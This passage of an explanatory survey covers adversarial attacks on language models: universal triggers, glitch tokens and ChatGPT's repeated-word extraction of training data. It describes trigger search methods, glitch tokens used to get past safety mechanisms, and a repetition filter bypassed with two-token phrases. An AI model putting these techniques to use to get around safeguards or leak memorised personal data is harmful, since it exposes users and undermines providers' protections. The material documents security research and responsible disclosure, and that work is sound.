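The "why" trigger clearly transferred to the other models. For the other questions, the tokens around the answer added 15 to 35 points on BiDAF but only about 2 to 10 on the other models. On QANet, the "when" trigger barely outperformed inserting "january 2014" alone. Searching on two copies of BiDAF at once, trained from different random starting points, improved seven of these nine weaker results, presumably because the trigger could no longer depend on the peculiarities of one copy.

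The GPT-2 trigger also worked on a version about three times as large, which produced explicitly racist text 58% of the time. All of these transfers were between closely related models. The SNLI models were trained on the same sentence pairs, and the question-answering models on the same paragraphs.

### Flaws in the training data

Shared training data explains most of the SNLI result. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to order, one for each label, and they fell into habits, such as using a negative word when someone asked them for a contradiction. Wallace and colleagues measured how closely each word went with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

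PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The result is positive when a word is more common under a label than in the whole collection, and zero when it is equally common in both. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for contradiction, and most of the other triggers ranked near the top for the label they produced. This is the same kind of shortcut that made Perspective score "I am a gay man" as toxic.

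They then reversed the process, taking words with high values for contradiction from the data without gradient search. Adding "tv" to the front of the hypothesis cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%. Nothing about "tv" contradicts a sentence about a man with a guitar, so this is better evidence of a real failure than "nobody" is. The result also means that an attacker who has the training data may not need the model's weights.

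Accuracy fell much less on pairs that were already contradictions, by 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models tend to predict entailment when premise and hypothesis share many words. A trigger can't add shared words, because it is the same for every premise.

In SQuAD, word statistics explained less. The successful "why" trigger contained "because", the word most typical of the text just before the answer to a "why" question. But when the researchers assembled twenty "why" triggers at random from such typical words, none of them ever produced the chosen answer. Word order also mattered, since shuffling the tokens of the successful trigger cut its success on BiDAF from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%.

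When the researchers cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", the triggers succeeded on 96% to 100% of questions. BiDAF evidently selected a phrase of the right type in the right surroundings, and only the rest of the question sometimes led it to a different answer. The attack also depended little on the content of the planted answer. Replacing "to kill american people" with "bomb in the classroom" raised the success rate to 44.5%.

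### Why nonsense moves GPT-2

Why triggers work on GPT-2 is less well understood. Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, used the same kind of search to steer the smallest GPT-2 towards or away from four claims, one each about the shape of the Earth, vaccines, climate change and the PizzaGate conspiracy theory. They generated 50 triggers for each combination of topic and stance. Triggers built from sentences in favour of vaccination succeeded 88% of the time on average. Those built from flat-Earth sentences averaged only 17%, but an attacker needs just one trigger, and the best of the 50 succeeded 75% of the time.

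To find out why the triggers worked, Heidenreich and Williams counted the word fragments that appeared most often in the flat-Earth triggers. Some were meaningless, such as "fff". Others, including "Illuminati" and "Hitler", have nothing to do with the shape of the Earth. "Illuminati" may have appeared alongside flat-Earth arguments on web pages in GPT-2's training data, but that wouldn't explain "fff". They list the cause as an open question and suggest that it may lie in the data, the way the model works, or both.

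*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposes a geometric explanation, that a model can represent a nonsense trigger in nearly the same place as a meaningful passage. It tests this on several triggers, including one meant to produce flat-Earth text. On average, GPT-2 represented that trigger much closer to the flat-Earth sentences the search had targeted than to other groups of sentences. But the trigger was also close to sentences arguing that the Earth is round, and some of the text it produced took that side. This suggests that a trigger fixes the topic more firmly than the opinion. The evidence is preliminary, and closeness alone doesn't show that it causes the output.

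### Can a filter spot the nonsense?

A trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes" looks easy to detect because its words are rare. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that they appeared an average of 14 times each in the classifier's training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words in ordinary reviews. A filter could also use a language model, which assigns low probabilities to the words of a jumbled phrase.

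In response, they searched over the inputs to a text generator instead of swapping tokens. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a fluent phrase, and the program used the gradient to adjust those numbers. Limits on how far the numbers could move kept the phrases readable. The program started from 256 random points and ranked the results by damage and fluency. One of its triggers, "combined energy efficiency", reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 19.96%.

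The fluent triggers were somewhat weaker than the older, nonsensical ones. With eight-word triggers, the new method reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 8.55%, compared with 2.85% for the older method. When human raters compared the two kinds of trigger, they chose the fluent kind as more natural in 78% of judgements. Raters who saw one text at a time called it natural in 44% of cases with a fluent trigger, 23% with an older one and 83% with none, so many people would still notice something odd. Two online grammar checkers also found fewer errors in the fluent triggers than in the older ones, about a fifth fewer for film reviews and at least half fewer for SNLI.

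*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a way to hide trigger words in claims given to systems that check them against evidence. A specially trained GPT-2 takes five trigger words and a piece of evidence and writes a coherent claim that includes the words.

Natural triggers also make it harder to say what counts as a failure. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) generated grammatical phrases that cut a film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. But one of these phrases is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and when it precedes a favourable review, there is some reason to classify the combined text as negative. Wallace and colleagues had excluded such words.

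In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020), Le, Park and Lee exploited the gradient search to detect attacks. They trained classifiers to react strongly to a few planted phrases, such as "queen gambit". Because a gradient search favors changes that most reduce the loss, it tends to end at or near one of these phrases. A second classifier then looks for the internal pattern that the phrases produce. In most tests against attackers who didn't know about the planted phrases, it caught up to 99% of the triggers and flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary texts. Detection dropped sharply when the attacker also had the second classifier and could search for triggers that avoided it.

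### Searches and defences in 2026

Researchers later extended gradient search to chat models to find sequences that make a model answer harmful requests, and reported their findings to the models' developers. Researchers disagree about how widely those sequences transfer between models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that they transferred inconsistently across 13 open models. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to break, even when the search ran directly on them. Models trained only to imitate good answers were highly susceptible, although they refused many unsafe requests without a trigger.

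Triggers from the original 2019 method barely affect newer chat models' performance on ordinary tasks. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, tested several kinds of trigger on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Average scores rose by 0.4 percentage points with triggers from the 2019 method and fell by 24.3 points with triggers from GCG, a later gradient search designed for jailbreaks.

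In the paper's own method, a small language model proposes short phrases, and the program rates each one by how much it reduces the probability of the first token the chat model would normally produce. The phrase that reduces it most on a single instruction becomes the trigger for all the others. This method lowered scores by 40.2 points, with drops ranging from 20.5 points on Llama 3.1 to 66.5 on Qwen2.5, where most of the degraded answers became very short.

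The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because GCG was designed to elicit harmful answers rather than wrong ones, and because the 2019 triggers went before the question while the other two methods' triggers went after it. When Wu and colleagues put their own triggers before the question, the loss was 25.1 points. The study used four small models from 2024 and tested no defences, so it can't show how the largest commercial systems would fare.

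*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) describes an attack on a commercial product, TypeSafe's Jev. Jev answers questions such as "Is this text about sport?" with probabilities instead of text, and developers use it to sort content and to screen what AI agents read. Its weights are secret, so the researchers searched using only queries. For each of nine document collections, they used ten examples to build one short ending to add to the documents. These endings reversed correct, confident answers on 114 of 264 documents (43%) that the search had not used, while a neutral note of the same kind reversed none.

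Because one model does many jobs, transfer took a new form, from one question to another. An ending built for a question about computer science papers reversed 90% to 100% of the answers in five other collections, each with its own question. This was the most extreme case; the average over all 72 combinations was 18%. Before publishing, Liu and colleagues reported the endings to TypeSafe through its security channel, with the exact inputs and Jev's responses so that the company could replay each case.

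Defences have not kept up with searches that adapt to them. Arockiaraj and colleagues retrained their film-review classifier on the triggers they had found, but this raised its accuracy under attack only from 12% to 48%. Jev ignored ordinary injected commands in all 10,240 of Liu and colleagues' paired tests, yet the endings found by search still worked. A warning in the developer's question to treat the text as untrusted didn't weaken the five endings that shared the most common form. Liu and colleagues also cite work by Nasr and others, who bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of those defences in their own tests.

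## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries the model barely saw in training

A glitch token is a single vocabulary entry that causes failures by itself, unlike the universal triggers of 2019, which were sequences of ordinary tokens that took a program to find. Developers create glitch tokens by accident. The best-known one is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (including the leading space), which ChatGPT could not repeat in early 2023.

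### How two researchers came upon the tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding the tokens while working on a method of searching for prompts that lead a model to a chosen reply. The method relied on tokens with related meanings tending to have similar embeddings. They sorted the 50,257 tokens in the GPT vocabulary into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster to identify its theme. The same few odd strings, such as " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept turning up, though they rarely belonged to the cluster.

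Many of the glitch tokens had embeddings close to the average of all the embeddings in GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. In the largest GPT-2 model, they tended to lie as far from the average as possible. The researchers' first guess, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings, was wrong.

A web search didn't explain the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". They then switched to an older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, because it let them set the temperature to 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. When asked to repeat the strings, this model replied that it couldn't hear, gave a different word, spelled out nonsense or insulted the user. It answered " guiActiveUn" with "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, although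 the same prompt should always get the same answer at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several next tokens had such similar probabilities that rounding errors determined which one was picked.

To compile a list of glitch tokens, the researchers asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, which left a few thousand suspected glitch tokens. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to repeat 374. About 241 of those were fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so made ChatGPT stall or produce an unrelated word, or made the GPT-3 model produce something bizarre.

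Their post doesn't mention giving OpenAI advance notice. In an update on 14 February 2023, they wrote that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but that the GPT-3 model still behaved strangely. They didn't know what OpenAI had changed. ChatGPT's answers had already changed during their research. It first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", then two weeks later as "406", and later stopped after the opening quotation mark.

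### One text for the vocabulary, another for the model

Many of the strings looked like pieces of online-shop software, Reddit threads or computer game logs. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI had used such pages to build the vocabulary but had left them out of the more carefully selected text it used to train the models.

GPT models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair as a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times. Suppose the sample contains only "cat" (50 times), "hat" (40 times) and "zog", a busy forum user's name (60 times).

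| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + t | 90 | at |
| 2 | z + o (tied with o + g) | 60 | zo |
| 3 | zo + g | 60 | zog |
| 4 | c + at | 50 | cat |

The developers then train a model on a much larger collection of text, which contains "cat" 5,000 times but leaves out the forum. The token "zog" never occurs in this collection, and neither does "zo", an intermediate token created in building "zog".

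Every token starts with a random embedding, say (0.02, −0.01) for "zog". Training adjusts a token's embedding when the token appears in the text, so "cat" might move to (0.9, 0.4) while "zog" stays near its starting point. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. If it shrinks them by 0.01% per step, an unused embedding keeps less than 1% of its length after 50,000 steps. When a user types "zog", the model receives an embedding that carries almost no information. It can't use the letters instead, because it never receives them.

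Repeating the token is difficult for a second reason. Each training step raises the probability of the token that came next and lowers the others. "Zog" never came next, so the model gives it a probability close to zero in any context.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) provides strong evidence for this explanation by comparing models that share GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on different text. It reports 67 confirmed under-trained tokens in the largest GPT-2, 200 in GPT-J and 103 in Phi-2. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among those confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2.

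The developers of GPT-NeoX used the same collection of text to build the vocabulary and train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 glitch tokens in that model. OLMo, which reuses the GPT-NeoX vocabulary but was trained on different data, had 175. Because OLMo's training text is public, Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token occurred in it. The counts closely matched what they had inferred from the embeddings.

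A single document can put a string into a model's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo used the public tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to trace several of its tokens about Swiss German dialects to one file of solutions for a Wordle game.

### Finding the tokens from the weights

Rumbelow and Watkins had to prompt a model with its whole vocabulary. Land and Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, developed a three-step method that takes less computation.

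Land and Bartolo begin with the tokenizer. They convert each token to text and back. If a different token or several tokens come back, nobody can produce the original by typing, so they class it as unreachable and set it aside. They also set aside tokens that contain only part of a character, because they can't put these into a test prompt. This step also revealed configuration errors. More than 1,400 emoji tokens were unreachable in Cohere's Command R models, and Google's Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported a problem with tokens for HTML tags.

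Next they rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look. Most of the models have separate input and output embeddings. For these models, the ranking uses the length of the input embedding, because weight decay shrinks unused embeddings towards zero.

Other models use one table for both purposes, and there the length is less useful. Every training step lowers the probability of all unused tokens together, which pushes their embeddings in a common direction. Land and Bartolo take the average embedding u of some tokens that they know are unused, such as blank placeholders, and compare every other embedding e with it:

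distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

The double bars denote the length of an embedding. The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If u is (0.6, 0.8), a token with embedding (0.3, 0.4) has a distance of 0 and is a strong candidate for a glitch token, while a token with embedding (0.8, −0.6) has a distance of 1.

Finally, Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts that make repetition very easy. One prompt shows a device repeatedly echoing the same token and leaves the last echo for the model to fill in. A normal token gets a high probability in that position. They confirm a token as under-trained only if its probability stays below 1% in all three prompts.

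Testing only the most suspicious 2% of tokens misses few glitch tokens in OLMo. Running the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, compared with 175 among the 993 most suspicious. But the method counts a token only if the model gives it a probability below 1% when prompted to repeat it. This threshold is strict, because it excludes a token with a probability of 5%, which the model will usually fail to repeat.

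### How many they found

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 | 18% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 637 | 53 | 8% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 | 69% |
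| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 1% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |

Confirmed glitch tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. Command R+ has a large vocabulary but few glitch tokens. Qwen's developers started with OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and added about 50,000 tokens, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean characters that never occur in normal text. Most of the tokens tested in Qwen and Gemma 2B failed, so both models probably have more glitch tokens beyond the 2% that Land and Bartolo tested.

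### Closed models

The ranking requires a model's weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. Land and Bartolo could still test candidate strings by asking a closed model to reformat a list of "passwords" in Python code without changing the passwords.

The researchers already had candidate glitch tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because OpenAI publishes its tokenizers and several open models use the same one. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these strings. Some replaced a string with another and then couldn't tell the two apart, and others began repeating themselves. GPT-4o's new, larger vocabulary introduced new glitch tokens, many apparently from Chinese advertisements. One token seemed to make the model end its reply.

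Land and Bartolo searched Anthropic's published Claude 2 tokenizer for long tokens contained in even longer ones, since these are often leftovers like "zo". Some caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer.

The tests can also reveal a model's origins. Mistral's closed "medium" model failed on strings that are under-trained tokens in Llama 2, which fits other evidence that Mistral derived it from a Llama model. Land and Bartolo tried only a few strings on each closed model, so they could show that glitch tokens existed but not how common they were.

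### GlitchMiner: searching for uncertainty

An embedding can look normal even though the model mishandles the token. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, therefore search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask it to repeat a token t and measure the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability that the model gives v. With only four possible tokens, the entropy is about 0.17 if the model gives 97% to one and 1% to each of the others, and about 1.39 if it gives 25% to each. In all ten models that Wu and colleagues tested, glitch tokens had higher entropy on average than normal ones.

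Starting from one token, GlitchMiner finds the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings and uses a gradient to estimate the entropy of each. This is the same first-order estimate as in the search for universal triggers, and GlitchMiner looks only at near neighbours to keep it accurate. The program then tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates and starts again from the one with the highest measured entropy. A token counts as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts. The model fails if it gives some other token a higher probability. This criterion is looser than Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold, so the counts from the two papers aren't comparable.

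Wu and colleagues also ran two older methods and applied their own criterion to the results. GlitchHunter, which Li, Liu and colleagues described in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), looks for clusters of glitch tokens among the embeddings. These are the numbers of glitch tokens among the first 2,000 that each method selected:

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo | GlitchMiner |
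|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Average of all ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner found 10.7% more glitch tokens on average than Land and Bartolo's method, but about four-fifths of the gain came from Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. On Llama 3.1, Land and Bartolo's method had found more after the first 1,000 tokens, 664 to GlitchMiner's 568.

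Land and Bartolo's ranking takes almost no computation because it only reads numbers already in the model. GlitchMiner computes a gradient for every batch of eight tokens, or 250 gradients for 2,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues report no running times, so it's hard to judge whether the additional glitch tokens GlitchMiner finds justify the extra computation. Land and Bartolo's older method seems sufficient for a quick check before releasing a model.

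### Repairs

One way to repair a glitch token is to remove it, so that the tokenizer splits the string into smaller pieces that the model knows, but this can also break normal tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this repair on two open models by deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, the share of faulty tokens in the vocabulary rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. Some normal tokens are built from glitch tokens. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", so deleting the rule for "rastructure" also prevents it from building "Infrastructure".

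Building a new tokenizer from text that resembles the training data addresses the cause of glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo recommend this, along with checking for unreachable tokens and doing a small trial run before the main training. An existing model can't simply switch to a new vocabulary, because its embeddings belong to the old one, so retraining the tokenizer is a remedy for the next model. A new vocabulary can also bring new glitch tokens, as happened with GPT-4o.

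A filter is quicker to add. It can block known glitch tokens or remove them from the input, but some of them are names that people have good reason to type. *GlitchPatch* gives the example of "fortawesome". The model described an icon library for websites when given "fort awesome" as two words, but a game about building forts when given the single word. Blocking the word would prevent the wrong answer, but it would also block legitimate questions.

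GlitchPatch leaves the user's text unchanged and replaces only the token number that the model receives. For each known glitch token, a program lists ways to spell the same string with normal tokens, tests the eight most promising, and stores the best one if it passes further checks. In the toy vocabulary, "zog" might become "z", "o", "g". Normal tokens keep their numbers, so the patch does not affect "Infrastructure".

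The other repairs that Tang and colleagues tested change the model itself. *GlitchProber* (2024) corrects intermediate values while the model runs. GlitchEdit mixes a faulty embedding with the embeddings of normal tokens near it, and GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component that switches on for the affected tokens.

| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed, average of ten models | Accuracy on practical tasks, average of five models |
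|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 67.8% |

The first column comes from tests of repeating, spelling and counting letters, the same skills that GlitchPatch uses to choose its replacements. The practical tasks (answering questions, copying text and completing code) are a fairer comparison. GlitchPatch still comes first on these, but the models using it got about a third of the answers wrong. *GlitchProber* reports an average repair rate of 50.06% on five other models, twice what it achieved here.

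Preparing GlitchPatch for each model took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight data-centre processors. Developers have to repeat the preparation whenever they change the weights or the tokenizer. GlitchPatch cannot handle some glitch tokens, including 5% of those in Qwen3.8-27B, because no combination of normal tokens spells the same string.

### Security risk or curiosity?

Some of these failures are harmless, such as a chatbot calling its user a banana, and one later reviewer of Rumbelow and Watkins's post valued it mainly for showing how alien these models can seem. The security scanner garak includes a test with 100 potential glitch tokens, but its documentation lists the test as inactive by default.

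Land and Bartolo take the risk more seriously, because assistants increasingly read web pages and files that strangers wrote. Someone could plant a glitch token in such a page to disrupt an assistant. They also warn that glitch tokens may help people get around a model's safeguards by pushing the model outside the conditions it was trained for.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team as *GlitchPatch*, makes the strongest claim. It reports that glitch tokens readily bypass safety mechanisms and that the effect transfers between model families and to commercial and moderation systems. GlitchEdit lowered the average rate of unsafe outputs from 96.36% to 2.87% across the models evaluated. The team disclosed the findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

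The figures in *GlitchPatch* are much lower. When the researchers inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, 23.4% of the outputs were unsafe, and GlitchPatch reduced this to 6.1%. The wording of the requests was identical before and after the repair, so most of the unsafe outputs depended on how the tokenizer had encoded the requests. Glitch tokens are therefore a real security concern, but the gap between 96% and 23% leaves the size of that concern very uncertain.

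Glitch tokens can disrupt ordinary work even when no attacker is involved. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models, and the models failed at least one of three practical tasks on 70.7% of them. If a programmer's code contains such a string, the model may return the code with the string changed.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

*GlitchPatch* found glitch tokens in all ten models it examined, including recent open models such as Gemma 4, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.8. It counts a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its letters, which gives rates of 12% to 20% of the vocabulary. These rates can't be compared with Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, and some of the failures may reflect models' general difficulty with letters. On the repetition test alone, Qwen3.8-27B failed on 6.8% of its vocabulary.

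Larger models fail to repeat fewer tokens from the same vocabulary. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed on 11,733 tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter version failed on 10,049. Qwen3.8-27B failed on 16,884, slightly fewer than the 17,377 for its predecessor of the same size, Qwen3.6-27B.

Most public evidence of glitch tokens in the leading closed models comes from user reports. Tang and colleagues cite such reports for GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. The GPT-6 report describes an endless loop of repeated tokens, but this doesn't prove that an under-trained token caused it. ChatGPT's rambling answers about a seahorse emoji, for instance, have a different cause. OpenAI could find out by checking how often the tokens in the prompt occurred in GPT-6's training data.

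## ChatGPT's repeated-word failure and the 90-day disclosure

In 2023, asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it start producing unrelated text. Some of that text was copied word for word from its training data, including real people's contact details. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe the failure in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* and explain how they traced the text to its likely source. The repeated words were ordinary, such as "poem", so the failure had a different cause from those triggered by glitch tokens.

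### Text that ChatGPT had memorised

A language model can reproduce some passages of its training text exactly. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call recovering the passages extraction. Companies then train the model further to act as a chat assistant and decline certain requests, a step known as alignment. Older extraction methods stop working after alignment because the model replies to a message instead of continuing it and may refuse to recite text.

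Nasr and colleagues first gave each model a few random tokens from Wikipedia and let it continue the text. They measured what share of the output consisted of long passages copied from the web.

| Model | Share of output copied |
|---|---|
| OPT, smallest version tested | 0.031% |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.789% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, not trained for chat | 0.852% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), older method | 0.02% |
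| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), repeated word | About 3% |

ChatGPT appeared to be the safest model in the study when tested with the older method, but it leaked the most when asked to repeat a word. It would repeat the word several hundred times and then "diverge", the researchers' term for abandoning the task and producing something else. Much of this output was nonsense, but a small part was memorised text. Some words worked over 100 times better than others, and only single-token words worked.

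The copied passages included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, program code, a bitcoin address and the full abstract of a paper in *Nature*. The longest was more than 4,000 characters long and came from a website's terms of service. The researchers also searched 15,000 outputs for personal information and confirmed it in 16.9% of them by finding the same details in their web collection. They counted fax numbers, web addresses and social media handles as well as names and birthdays, so the figure doesn't measure how many outputs exposed a private person. They put the number of people affected at "dozens".

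### How the researchers proved it

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so outsiders could not search it for the passages. Nasr and colleagues instead combined four public datasets built for training language models into a nine-terabyte collection. They built an index, called a suffix array, that lists every position in the collection in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can look up a passage by halving the search range with each comparison, so searching a trillion entries requires about 40 comparisons.

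The researchers counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row, about 38 words, exactly matched text in the collection. To choose that length, they measured the coincidental overlap between one of the datasets and news articles written after it was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, no match was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that to be safe. They also threw out matches that consisted of blank space or lists of numbers.

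Queries costing $200 produced more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same $200.

To estimate how much more a bigger budget would recover, the researchers used a statistical method called Good–Turing. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance that the next memorised passage will be a new one:

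P(new) ≈ n₁ / n

Here n₁ is the number of passages seen exactly once, and n is the number of all memorised passages seen, counting repeats. ChatGPT produced over 93% of its memorised passages only once and 4% of them twice. For every 100 different passages, n₁ is about 93 and n is at least 110. The next memorised passage would therefore be new somewhat more than 80% of the time, so many were clearly still unseen.

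Extrapolating with this method gave a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. The researchers thought the true number was far higher, because the same method had needed 500 million examples from the open model GPT-J before its estimate settled. They therefore assumed that ChatGPT would keep yielding new text roughly as GPT-J had, which gave hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte. People usually quote the gigabyte figure, but it depends on the two models behaving similarly.

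### What the matches cannot show

A match shows that the text was on the public web, but not that OpenAI took it from a particular page, and it doesn't directly show that OpenAI trained on it. Coincidence can be ruled out for a bitcoin address, which is a long random string. Predictable text is harder to judge. If a model that had never seen a passage could guess each token with probability q, it would reproduce 50 tokens with probability q⁵⁰. That is about one in a quadrillion when q is 0.5, but 0.5% when q is 0.9 and 61% when q is 0.99. Some of the recovered passages, such as a list of countries in alphabetical order, may be almost as predictable as text with a q of 0.99.

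*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that producing a training sequence does not by itself prove extraction, and that researchers should run the same test on comparable text from outside the training data. Its simplest example is a chatbot that repeats whatever the user pastes in, whether or not the text was in its training data. That objection does not apply to the repeated-word result, because the prompt contained none of the text that came out. The news articles also served as a rough control, although they measure how often human writers happen to produce the same text rather than how well a model can guess it.

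The method also misses a lot of memorised text. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 on the web, but the collection had revealed only 70. The method doesn't count a copy with one changed word in every 50 tokens, and it would have missed any private or licensed documents ChatGPT reproduced that were in none of the four public datasets. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) says more generally that extraction finds only some of what a model has memorised, and cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

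### From discovery to publication

The researchers gave the fullest account of the dates in a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | Milad Nasr notices ChatGPT's odd behaviour while working on another paper |
| 31 July | The team finds long stretches of the output in The Pile, a public training dataset |
| Early August | Several other people come across the behaviour independently |
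| 30 August | The team sends OpenAI a draft of its paper |
| 28 November | The team publishes, exactly 90 days later |

The 90-day period came from conventional software security, where Google's Project Zero and others give vendors that long to fix a bug. Waiting carried some risk because the behaviour was already public. One person had posted about it on Twitter, though neither he nor the others who had noticed it realised that the output was training data. The team also sent drafts to the makers of the open models in the study.

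OpenAI began filtering out prompts that repeated a single token many times around the time of publication, according to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account by two Dropbox security researchers. In December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT now flagged requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its rules. Mezha.Media, relaying that report, said the chatbot repeated the word several dozen times before the warning appeared. ChatGPT declined the request in another test, described in International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*. OpenAI may therefore also have changed the model's behaviour and added a check on its output. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* pointed out that the terms of service did not explicitly prohibit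 the request.

### Exploit and vulnerability

In their blog post, the researchers predicted that such measures would not solve the problem. They distinguished a vulnerability, which is a flaw open to attack, from an exploit, which is one way of attacking it. If a website passes visitors' input straight to its database, a visitor can type a command to delete a table. A firewall that rejects any message containing "drop table" stops that command, but the website still passes all other input to the database.

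The ChatGPT exploit consisted of asking the model to repeat a word endlessly. The researchers identified two vulnerabilities behind it, which a filter on repeated words does not affect: the model had memorised a great deal of text, and it could diverge from its chat training.

Nasr and colleagues had reported that only single-token words caused the failure, and OpenAI's filter looked for repeated single tokens. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood of Dropbox got past the filter by repeating certain two-token phrases. GPT-3.5 responded with text from a software manual, and GPT-4 with a passage from the Book of Genesis.

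This evidence was weaker than the original study's. The longest matching sentence from the manual had 43 tokens, short of the 50 that Nasr and colleagues required, and the Bible passage was close to a published translation but not identical. OpenAI nevertheless confirmed both findings as training-data extraction vulnerabilities. Dropbox reported them on 24 January, and OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication. By 29 January a wider filter was blocking the phrases, and OpenAI let Dropbox publish on 19 March, before the 90 days were up.

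Five days were enough to widen a filter, but removing memorised text from a model would take much longer, since it would presumably mean retraining the model on different data. It is also unclear what data to use. Models memorise duplicated passages more readily, but when the developers of Pythia, an open model, removed duplicate documents from its training text, Nasr and colleagues could still extract almost as much text in total.

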